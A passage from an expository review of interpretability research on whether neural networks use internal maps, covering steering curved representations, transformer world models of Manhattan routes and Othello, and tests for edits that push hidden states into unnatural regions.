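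Two other studies support the comparison. *Curveball Steering* (2026) shows in tests on artificial surfaces that the advantage of curved steering grows with the curvature. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from data, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the days or ages to draw their curves.

These experiments show that the curved arrangement affects the output, but not that the model uses it to calculate. In all four language tasks, the states encode the answer the model is about to give, so the curves fail Li and colleagues' second condition. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds months at layer 18, so steering at layer 28 changes the result after the addition is over. Wurgaft and colleagues say that future work should edit intermediate quantities as well.

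### Good predictions from an inconsistent map

Researchers can also test whether a network's behaviour fits a single, consistent world without examining its hidden states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" or "southwest". The trained networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and linear probes could usually read the current intersection from their hidden states.

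A network can predict legal turns well without a consistent map. Suppose two intersections, A and B, both allow only north and east. A network that confuses them will still predict a legal turn at either one. But if the next intersection north of A allows a turn west and the one north of B doesn't, the mistake shows up one move later. In some worlds, mistakes like this take much longer to show up. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

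Two tests use longer sequences. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should recognise continuations that are legal in only one of them. The compression test checks a consequence of algebraic correspondence, since sequences of moves with the same result in the world should also be equivalent for the network.

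| Routes used in training | Probe finds the intersection | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of moves are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the network trained on random walks failed the compression test about half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained flyovers and streets with impossible directions. They then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

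There was a similar split in Othello. A network trained on artificial games did well on both tests, but a network trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board. The two networks had scored about the same on the usual legal-move and probe tests.

### A faithful map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's hidden states when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. With these directions, they identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

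The researchers then tested whether the network used these directions. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the direction for X from the hidden state and added the one for T. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without an edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the edit used the direction of a random intersection. Directions taken from linear probes succeeded at most 59% of the time, although the probes identified intersections almost as accurately as the original directions did (98.1% compared with 99.7%).

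In another test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. As in our test with the day after Monday, the experimenter sets the starting state and the network makes the move, so this is better evidence of algebraic correspondence than an edit followed by a read-out. But the test covers only single moves, so it doesn't show how well the network would follow a chain of moves from an edited position.

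These directions tend to be similar for intersections that allow the same moves, more so than for intersections that are close together in the city. A linear map can still read latitude and longitude from the directions almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but the researchers did not show that the network uses this information.

A network with a good map can still make illegal turns when it confuses one intersection with another. Beckmann and colleagues found that it stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When a ride is long and the destination is still far away, which rarely happens in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network's move is often still legal, because the intersections it is most likely to confuse allow the same moves.

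They also question the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the correct shared intersection was readable from the hidden states after both routes, although the network failed the test on 94 of them. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the intersection remained readable in 99.8% of cases. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of the whole ride (the route plus its continuation). On a hard ride, the hidden states can stop tracking the correct position even if they encoded it correctly at the end of the route. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports this explanation.

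The two studies partly address different questions. Vafa and colleagues define a world model by the sequences a network accepts, so a map that the network can't use reliably doesn't meet their definition, however accurate it is. They also seem to be right about the networks trained on shortest paths. When Beckmann and colleagues examined such networks, they could reliably identify fewer than one in five intersections.

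### What a network carries over to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a network by training it a little further on a new task. For Othello, the task might be to predict a random label, 0 or 1, assigned to each board position, after training on a few lists of moves with their labels. If the network uses the board position to make its predictions, it should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. Over many random labellings, it should also treat different boards differently. This second check is needed because a network that gave every input the same label would pass the first.

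A related test used a transformer that had learned to predict planets' orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. When it was trained further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. They implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. In Othello, the networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves, even if the boards were different.

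Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the street network, alongside an accurate map, and it made errors less harmful. A network that tends to group states by their legal moves may therefore still have a map. The further training also changes the network, so this test shows which structure is easy to apply to a new task. A network could use a structure for its original task but fail to apply it to another.

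### Edits that create unnatural states

We can learn about a network's normal operation from an intervention only if the network can process the edited state in its normal way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often produce states unlike any the network reaches by itself. Suppose we take the first coordinate of Monday, (1, 0), and the second coordinate of Wednesday, (−0.22, 0.97), on the weekday circle. The result is (1, 0.97), which lies 1.40 from the centre, although every real day lies at exactly 1.

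Rotating the circle by 51.4° avoids this problem because it moves each day to another day's position. Rotating it by half that angle would put the state between two days. But even after a 51.4° rotation, the rest of the hidden state may still contain signs of the original day, such as the word "Monday", and this combination may never occur naturally.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from what they call pernicious ones. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

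W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so the unnatural part has no effect. A pernicious edit activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. This pathway may even produce the answer that the researcher expected, which would make a false hypothesis look correct. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without making the edits less accurate.

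Wurgaft and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping edits on a surface fitted to natural states helps rule out the trivial alignments that Sutter and colleagues constructed. But staying close to natural states may not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an edit could activate them. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could identify which edits had succeeded only because of them. In a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", these edits tended to be closer to natural states than the edits that worked without the pathways.

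Liu and Chen therefore rerun the network with the edit while holding each later neuron within the range it has on real inputs that lead to the same answer. If the edit's effect disappears, the effect depended on abnormal activity. This test usually identified the planted pathways, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

They also applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit in a grammar task, where a search procedure had to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the information. The danger therefore seems greatest when a search procedure finds the edit. Fixing the edit in advance, such as a turn of 51.4°, leaves less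 room for finding a hidden pathway.

Li and colleagues recommend testing a supposed causal model on states outside those the network normally reaches. Natural states can't separate features that always occur together. If storms with low pressure always have a clear eye, only an unnatural state can show which of the two a network responds to. Researchers can edit a hidden state to change one feature without the other, then use Liu and Chen's test to check whether the later layers still work within their normal range.
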